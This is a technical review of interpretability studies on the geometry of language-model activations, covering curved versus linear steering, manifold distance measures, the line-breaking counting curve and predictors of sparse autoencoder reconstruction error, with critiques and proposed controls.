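*Curveball Steering* uses artificial data to connect bending with steering. Two classes of points lie on separate patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ, which a random linear map places in 512 dimensions. The curvature setting κ ranges from 0.1 to 20, so the radius falls from 100 to 0.5. The steering strength ranges from 0 to 20, and linear steering adds a vector of that length pointing from one class average to the other. The curved method came at least as close to the target class as linear steering in 72.9% of the combinations of κ and steering strength. For κ above 10, its points were about three times closer to the training data than those of linear steering.

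These results confound curvature with size. If the random map preserves lengths, a step of 20 is a fifth of the radius of the largest sphere but 40 times the radius of the smallest, where no two points are more than 1 apart. A step of 20 would also overshoot a flat patch that small. And if the patches cover the same angles at every κ, the noiseless clouds are scaled copies of one another and have identical corrected distortion ratios.

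The curved method has a built-in protection against overshooting. In the artificial experiments, it turns a steered point back into an activation by taking a weighted average of training points. However strong the steering, this average cannot leave the region the training points span, and the correction added afterwards does not grow with the strength. The method would therefore stay near the data even if the data were flat. To isolate the effect of curvature, one would have to set the step to a fixed fraction of the distance between the classes and repeat the test on flat patches of the same size.

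### Steering language models

The researchers also steered two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For the four behaviours, they measured the largest increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-option question. For four traits of open-ended responses, they measured the change in a judge's score out of 100.

| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
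|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curveball steering did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons and linear steering in five, with one tie. Curveball steering was clearly better on behaviours, especially in Phi, where linear steering had almost no effect. On traits in Llama, linear steering was much stronger, with an average change of 49 points compared with 28 for curveball steering. The paper's summary that curveball steering consistently outperforms linear steering therefore holds for only part of the table.

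These gains do not validate the distortion measurement, because the steering method never uses the decoders, their metric or a geodesic. It uses polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which applies ordinary principal component analysis to the activation coordinates together with products of two or three of them. The method keeps 20 components and moves an activation along the difference between the class averages in the space of these components. It then finds an activation that approximately corresponds to the result and adds back the part of the original that the components could not reproduce. These steps all use ordinary Euclidean inner products, so the steered activations would have been the same even if every measured ratio had been 1.

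The researchers' own explanation for the gains doesn't require bending either. When they divided the corrigibility activations into clusters, the best steering direction differed between clusters, and the curved method adapts its direction to the starting point. The best direction can also differ between clusters in a flat plane. Suppose one kind of prompt needs a push along the horizontal axis and another needs a push along the vertical axis. The average direction is 45 degrees off for both, so a method that adapts to the prompt does better.

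In Llama, the results more closely track a different statistic, the rank correlation between the length of the curved method's step from each activation and the distance from that activation to its match in the other class. This correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, where the curved method clearly did better. It was between −0.42 and 0.14 for the other five concepts, and linear steering did better on four of these. The researchers suggest using the correlation to decide which method to apply. It takes little compute and needs no decoder, but the pattern comes from eight concepts in one model. The published distortion ratios cannot be compared in this way, because they cover only the four behaviours.

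### Separating stretching from path length

In a later study, *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tried to distinguish unequal stretching from the effect of following a curved path. They averaged the activations of three language models over 40 questions for each of about 2,000 personas, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician". They then tested how often different distance measures placed a persona closer to one that behaves similarly than to one that behaves differently, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

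| Distance | Unequal stretching | Graph paths | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | no | no | 62.1% |
| Mahalanobis | yes, the same everywhere | no | 64.3% |
| Isomap | no | yes | 65.8% |
| Full method | yes, varying from place to place | yes | 68.2% |

Mahalanobis distance divides each direction by its standard deviation. This is a linear operation that can also be applied to a flat cloud, so the gain of 2.2 points over Euclidean distance is not evidence of bending. Graph paths score 3.7 points higher than Euclidean distance, which is better evidence that the arrangement of the data matters. However, clusters and gaps also affect graph paths, and noise lengthens them. Xu and colleagues present the step from Mahalanobis to Isomap as the contribution of the graph, but this step also removes the rescaling by standard deviation, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

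Their distortion ratio has the same flaw as the one in *Curveball Steering*. The geodesic distance is in units of local standard deviations, while the Euclidean distance in the denominator is in units of activation. They recommend geodesic steering for ratios above 1.2, which covers about 60% of random pairs, but multiplying all activations by a constant would change which pairs qualify. The accuracy comparison does not have this problem, because it depends only on which of two distances is larger.

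### A narrower argument and its controls

A weaker version of the argument could still succeed. If the corrected ratio for distant activations is reliably above 1, and the decoded surface fits the data between them, then a straight line between those activations leaves the region where natural activations lie. That would be a reason to distrust long steps along a fixed direction, but it would not show whether a direction encodes the concept. Short steps would be affected much less. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line between two points is only 0.03 from the circle if the points are 30 degrees apart, but 1 from it if they are opposite each other.

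The most important control is a Gaussian cloud with the same mean, covariance and number of points as the real activations. Its true geodesics are straight, so any corrected ratio above 1 comes from error in the fitted decoders. The original latent ratio would probably be well above 1 for this cloud too. If it were as high as the ratio for the real activations, that ratio would be no evidence of bending.

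A single Gaussian does not reproduce the gap between the two classes, and about half of all random pairs cross that gap because the datasets contain equal numbers of deliberately contrasting answers. Disagreement between decoders can add length to paths across the gap even when both clusters are flat, so a second control should match the mean and covariance of each class separately.

The latent dimension also has to vary. Suppose a decoder with a single latent coordinate winds across a flat square of side 1 in passes 0.1 apart. Two neighbouring points on adjacent passes can then be 2.1 apart along the curve, which gives a corrected ratio of 21 even though the data are flat. The ratio is credible only if it is stable over a range of latent dimensions, and it should differ from the Gaussian control throughout that range.

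Finally, the same procedure should recover known ratios of geodesic to straight-line distance from artificial manifolds with the sample size, dimension and noise of a real layer. On a circle, the ratio should average 1.17 for random pairs and reach at most 1.57. The test cases should also include the sparse cones of the linear representation hypothesis. If real activations gave the same ratios as those cones, their long geodesics would match the hypothesis's prediction.

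## Whether measured geometry changes interpretability findings

Most studies that connect geometry to a model's behaviour don't use a decoder. They average the activations that share a label, such as a weekday, and draw a curve or surface through the averages. Such a measurement changes an interpretability finding only if researchers would have reached a different conclusion without it. It also matters whether an error in the measurement could reverse the conclusion.

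### Distances along labelled curves

Wurgaft and colleagues did this at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, with the same kinds of tasks as Oozeer and colleagues (weekdays, months, letters and ages). They averaged the activations for each correct answer, reduced these averages to 64 principal components, and fitted a curve through them. They also fitted a second curve through the averages of the model's output distributions, using Hellinger distance.

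The distance between any two answers can be measured along each curve. The first two columns of the table give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The last column gives an estimate of this correlation for randomly placed points.

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line between activations | Along a path through random points |
|---|---|---|---|
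| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | about 0.98 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | about 0.99 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | above 0.99 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | above 0.99 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that distances along the two curves are approximately proportional, and therefore that the activations and the outputs share a geometry. But much of the correlation between these distances follows from how the curves are constructed. On both curves, the route from age 10 to age 50 passes through the same 39 intermediate ages, so both distances grow with the number of steps, whatever the curves' shapes.

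Suppose each age gets a random point in one 64-dimensional space and an unrelated random point in another, and straight segments join the points in each space in order of age. Distances between random points in 64 dimensions vary by only about 9%, so the segments are nearly equal in length. The distance along either path is then almost proportional to the difference in age, and the two sets of path distances correlate at above 0.99, even though the spaces share only the age labels. Straight-line distances in one space would have a correlation near zero with path distances in the other.

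The analysis in the paper's appendix excludes pairs of points on the same stretch of curve, because they would inflate the correlation, but it has no control with randomly placed points. Compared with such a control, the correlations along the curves are unremarkable, and the one for months is low. The gap between the first two columns is not evidence of curvature, since random points would produce a wider gap. The straight-line correlations, which Wurgaft and colleagues present as the weaker result, are more informative because they would be near zero if the activations did not reflect the order of the answers.

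The researchers took the order of the letters and ages from the labels, but they ordered the weekdays and months by the angle of each average in the two leading principal components, so the order of the weekdays and months is itself a finding. Seven points can lie around a ring in 360 orders, so the calendar order of the weekdays is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Steering along the curves

This problem does not affect the steering experiments, because the model itself produces the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation in 50 steps from the average activation for one answer to the average for another, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured how far the model's output p was from the nearest point q on the output curve, using −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The deviation in the table is the sum of these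 values over all 50 steps.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a series of outputs along the output curve, then started with a straight line of activations and adjusted it until the model produced those outputs. The last two columns show how closely the adjusted path and the straight line fit the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task | Deviation, curve | Deviation, line | Fit, adjusted path | Fit, line |
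|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The line deviates nearly three times as much as the curve in every task, but the absolute size of the deviation varies. The typical overlap Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) is 0.98 on the line and 0.99 on the curve for weekdays, but 0.76 on the line and 0.90 on the curve for ages.

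Part of the difference may come from how much of the activation each method replaces. Steering along the line replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components and left the rest of the prompt's activation unchanged. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted both methods to the 64 components, the line and the curve deviated by similar amounts. But their steering rarely reached the target answer, so it may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

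The reverse experiment avoids this asymmetry, since the path and the line lie in the same subspace. It has a different weakness for months, letters and ages, where the researchers added a small penalty to keep the activation's norm close to the norms at the two ends. A straight line between two points on a circle around the origin passes closer to the origin, so this penalty alone can push the path outwards, towards the circle. The best evidence in the study that the outputs depend on the path comes from weekdays, where the researchers used no penalty and the fit still rose from 0.42 to 0.77.

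These results support the order and position of the averages more strongly than the smooth curve between them. To make the model answer "Tuesday", the path has to pass near activations that normally produce "Tuesday". A chain of straight segments from each day's average to the next would also pass near those activations, and would be a useful control. The results also fit Gupta and colleagues' account of the ring as seven discrete states.

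A researcher can change the answer from Monday to Thursday without the curve, by moving towards the Thursday average. Following the curve also passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, but this makes little difference to someone who only wants the final answer, because both paths aim for the same average. The steering never uses the measured distances, so errors in them could not reverse the steering results. Such errors could change the correlations, especially for letters, where each average comes from only about two prompts.

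### Grids and a moving car

In another test, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary nouns to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder. Each prompt listed 2,048 nouns from a random walk on the graph. They averaged the activations for each node and fitted a surface through the averages, using the known positions of the nodes as coordinates. Distances along the activation and output surfaces correlated at 0.99 for both graphs. For straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder.

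The nouns were assigned arbitrarily, so the model can only have learned this arrangement from the prompt. The high straight-line correlations therefore show that the activations acquire the graph's layout within a single prompt. Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the predictions across the graph in that direction, with little sideways movement. Moving in a straight line made the predictions jump between the ends.

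The last test used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.996, while straight-line distances gave a correlation of 0.06. But the researchers calculated the "output" here from the activations, as a distribution over positions based on an activation's distance from the average activation for each position. Both curves therefore describe the same activations, so a close match is unsurprising. The decoded images are better evidence, because the car moved smoothly up the hill along the curve but was blurred or ambiguously placed along the straight line.

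### Readable concepts that are hard to steer

A linear probe can read a concept accurately even when moving activations along a fixed direction has side effects. *The Shape of Beliefs* demonstrates this with a concept whose true value is known, the mean of a normal distribution. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from normal distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution.

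Linear probes identified which of the nine means a prompt used with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. Even so, adding the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 to raise the mean of the predictions also changed their spread, which was much too large when the mean reached 500. Steering along a curve through the average activations for the intermediate means kept the spread closer to 100.

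If an activation halfway between the two averages produced an equal mixture of the two distributions, the mean would be 500 as intended, but the variance would be 100² + 200² = 50,000, for a standard deviation of 224. The model may not mix the distributions in exactly this way, but the example shows that a correct mean does not guarantee a correct distribution.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further away, so no single direction worked over the whole range. Steering along a path built from the probe vectors preserved the spread for means between 300 and about 500, but not much beyond. The paper calls the number of directions that the probe vectors span the manifold's "intrinsic dimensionality", but this is a linear dimension.

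The curve changes the advice on steering here, but a researcher could discover the side effect without the curve by checking the spread of the outputs. The experiment uses no dimension or curvature estimates, so errors in them could not reverse the finding. It orders the averages by their labels and uses the model's outputs to test whether the path works.

The approach has limits even with known labels. The researchers fitted one curve for changes in the mean and another for changes in the standard deviation, then added the movements along the two curves to predict the averages for other combinations of mean and standard deviation. The predictions did not match the measured averages, so two good curves were not enough to reconstruct the surface that contains them.

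### A mechanism that a probe misses

Geometry has contributed most to explaining how a language model breaks lines. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

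The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six principal components contain 95% of the variance between the averages. Ten sparse features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. A linear probe also predicted the count after the first layer with an R² of 0.985, a result that on its own could suggest the model stores the count as a single number along one direction.

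The curve helps explain how the model compares the count with the line width. Attention compares vectors through inner products. If the count c and the width w were single numbers along one direction, their inner product would be cw, which is large whenever both are large, even if they are far apart. If they are angles on a circle, the inner product is cos(c − w), which is largest when the two are equal. Rotating one vector by δ beforehand moves the maximum to where the angles differ by δ.

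Some attention heads, the components that carry out these comparisons, rotate one counting curve relative to the other so that they respond when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate. The model then represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The word fits if its length is no greater than the number of remaining characters, so a flat boundary separates the cases in which the model should break the line from the rest.

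Interventions support this account. Removing the subspace that contains the averages greatly increased the model's error only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

The researchers first tried probes and interventions but made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They then used sparse features to identify the right quantities, and only then found the curve by averaging activations by label. They warn that this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is difficult for concepts without an obvious numerical label.

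The curve is one-dimensional because the researchers averaged over a single label, so its dimension does not come from an estimator. The number of linear dimensions depends on the chosen cut-off, but the explanation would work equally well with five or eight instead of six. The explanation would be undermined if the rotations did not line up the two curves, which researchers can check directly in the attention heads' weights.

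Two later studies examine how this mechanism develops and how widely it occurs. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* trained a small model to predict line breaks at one fixed width. The counting curve appeared together with accurate predictions, and removing its subspace had no effect early in training, before the curve had formed. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in four open models with 410 million to 9 billion parameters. They found that model size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines, and that automatic descriptions of the sparse features that track position can be wrong.

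### Choosing among candidate shapes

When the shape is unknown, researchers can list several candidates and ask which fits best. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, do this for dates, durations and other expressions of time. For each candidate they define a distance d between labels. For dates on a circle, this is the length of the chord between the two days. They then look for a linear map W to three dimensions that makes the distances between mapped activations match d. The score is the stress on activations held out from the fit:

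Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²,

where the sums run over all pairs and zero is a perfect fit.

One study compared seven candidate shapes, including lines, circles and clusters, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. When the prompt asked which of three people was born first, a circle usually fitted the activations for the dates best. When it asked who was born in summer, the same dates usually formed clusters. A probe that tested only whether the date was readable from the activations could miss this change.

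Fitting shapes to labels risks finding whatever shape one looks for, so the researchers repeated the analysis of durations with shuffled labels. In three models, the stress was between 0.07 and 0.11 for the real labels and about 0.6 for the shuffled ones, so the method does not fit a line to arbitrary data.

Choosing between plausible shapes is much harder. For cities, a sphere fitted best in all three models tested, as expected, but in Llama 3.2 3B the stress was 0.10 for the sphere and 0.15 for a flat map. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are often close, and use repeated resampling to establish which shape fits best with statistical significance. This makes the ranking more reliable, but it cannot reveal a better shape that they did not test.

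Several shapes are also likely to fit because the linear map can ignore most of the activation. It therefore tests whether the activation contains a given shape, not whether the whole cloud has that shape. For example, the first two coordinates of the ten-coordinate curve x(θ) from the discussion of linear dimension trace a perfect circle. A weighted sum of the curve's five sine coordinates also approximates a straight line in θ, apart from a jump where the curve closes, and accounts for 89% of the variance in θ. Both a circle and a line would therefore fit, although the curve is neither.

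Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the subspace they had found. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding noise to two dimensions of the date's activation at the first layer reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the subspace matters, but a linear probe for the date might have located much the same subspace. An error in the stress could change which shape is selected, for example a semicircle instead of a circle, but not the finding that these few dimensions contain information the model needs.

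In all four studies, the labels supply the order or the candidate shape. Wurgaft and colleagues say that a method without labels would make their approach much more widely applicable. Such a method would have to rely on estimators that have large errors in high dimensions.

### Predicting sparse autoencoder error

The study that relies most on such estimators concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder has a width n, the number of directions in its dictionary, and a sparsity k, the number it uses for each activation. Earlier work at a single layer of GPT-4 found that the reconstruction error L roughly follows

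L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

The exponent α describes how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows. B is the error that remains however wide the dictionary becomes. If α is 0.18 and B is zero, quadrupling the width removes 22% of the error.

Zaher and colleagues fitted this relationship at every layer of the language models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using 844 published sparse autoencoders. They then tested whether each layer's geometry predicts its exponent at k = 50. They estimated dimension with TwoNN and scored curvature by applying principal component analysis to neighbourhoods of two sizes. They measured geometry and reconstruction error on different texts to keep the measurements separate.

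The exponent varies smoothly with depth, so any quantity that also varies smoothly with depth could appear to predict it. As a control, the researchers held out blocks of adjacent layers, along with one neighbouring layer on each side, and predicted their exponents from the remaining layers. The table gives the R² of the ordinary fit and of these predictions. A negative R² means the predictions were less accurate than always predicting the average.

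| Predictor | 2B, fitted | 2B, held out | 9B, fitted | 9B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature score | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature score | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The geometric measures predict how hard unseen layers are to reconstruct much better than depth does. A regression on the curvature score also transferred between the two models, with an R² of 0.92 from the smaller to the larger and 0.97 in the other direction. Without these measurements, researchers would know that some layers are harder to reconstruct but could not predict which. Based on the measurements, Zaher and colleagues propose that sparse autoencoders meet a "geometric wall" because combinations of a few straight directions approximate a curved manifold poorly.

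The held-out test gives geometry an advantage over depth, because the researchers measure geometry in the held-out block of layers, while a function of depth has to extrapolate into it. Any other layer-specific measurement related to the exponent would have the same advantage. After the researchers removed the part of the exponent that a flexible curve in depth could explain, geometry no longer predicted the remainder on held-out layers. They attribute this to the strong correlation between geometry and depth.

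Most layers have autoencoders of only two widths, too few to estimate the exponent α and the floor separately, so the researchers assumed no floor when fitting all the layers. This underestimates α wherever a floor exists. For example, if widening the dictionary halves the reducible error from 0.10 to 0.05, the total error also halves when there is no floor, but falls only from 0.20 to 0.15 when the floor is 0.10. Across the three layers of the 2B model with more widths, α fell from 0.23 to 0.12 when the researchers ignored the floor but stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when they included it. Curvature therefore seems to predict the height of the floor more than the rate of improvement.

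Even the floor may be partly due to incomplete training. The widest autoencoders, with about a million directions, were trained on 16 billion tokens, while Zaher and colleagues calculate that full training would take about 60 billion.

### Variance spread as a rival explanation

The spread of variance over linear directions might predict the error as well as curvature does, but Zaher and colleagues did not include it as a baseline. A sparse autoencoder with 50 active features can exactly reconstruct a flat cloud that extends evenly in 30 directions, but generally not one that extends evenly in 1,000, even though neither cloud is curved. Zaher and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders trained on flat Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions had an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 Small. They attribute this to the noise's high dimension.

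Like Mabrok's measure, the curvature score uses the share of local variance outside a leading subspace, which here has as many directions as the estimated dimension. The score is this share for the nearest 200 neighbours minus the share for the nearest 30. If the estimated dimension is too low, as it often is with TwoNN, even a flat patch can have a high score. Suppose a flat patch extends evenly in 100 directions and the estimate is 20. With 30 neighbours, the 20 leading directions miss roughly 17% of the variance, because so few points span at most 30 directions. With 200 neighbours, they miss roughly 59%, so the score is about 0.4.

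To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32 active features on 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds had between 4 and 16 dimensions and varied in curvature. Among those with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. At the largest dictionary width, curvature explained 51% of the variation in error and dimension explained 23%. The autoencoders had almost no error on the 13 flat manifolds.

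This is strong evidence that bending can increase the error, but it does not separate the effect of bending from that of variance spread, because each bend also moves some of the variance into new linear directions. The flat manifolds had at most 16 dimensions, so 32 active features could always span them. The missing comparison is between a bent manifold and a flat cloud with the same variance in each direction. If the two had similar errors, variance spread would be the better explanation.

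The same comparison is possible with real activations. One could replace each layer's activations with Gaussian samples that have the same mean and covariance, calculate the curvature scores, and train new autoencoders. Any remaining differences between layers would come from variance alone. Adding the participation ratio or the von Neumann entropy to the regression would take less computation and could be done first. Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy and estimated dimension vary across layers in nearly the same way, so entropy would probably predict a good part of the variation. It is not known whether it would predict as well as the curvature score.

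Biased estimators can still produce a score that predicts the error accurately, but the bias could reverse the explanation. If the score mainly reflects variance in many flat directions, the wall would have little to do with curvature, and methods designed for curved manifolds would not remove it.

The results also depend on the Euclidean metric, as Zaher and colleagues acknowledge. This metric suits their purpose because sparse autoencoders minimise Euclidean reconstruction error. But they do not compute the output metric, and curvature under that metric could rank the layers differently. Their measurements therefore predict where reconstruction is difficult, but not whether the information lost at those layers affects the model's output.
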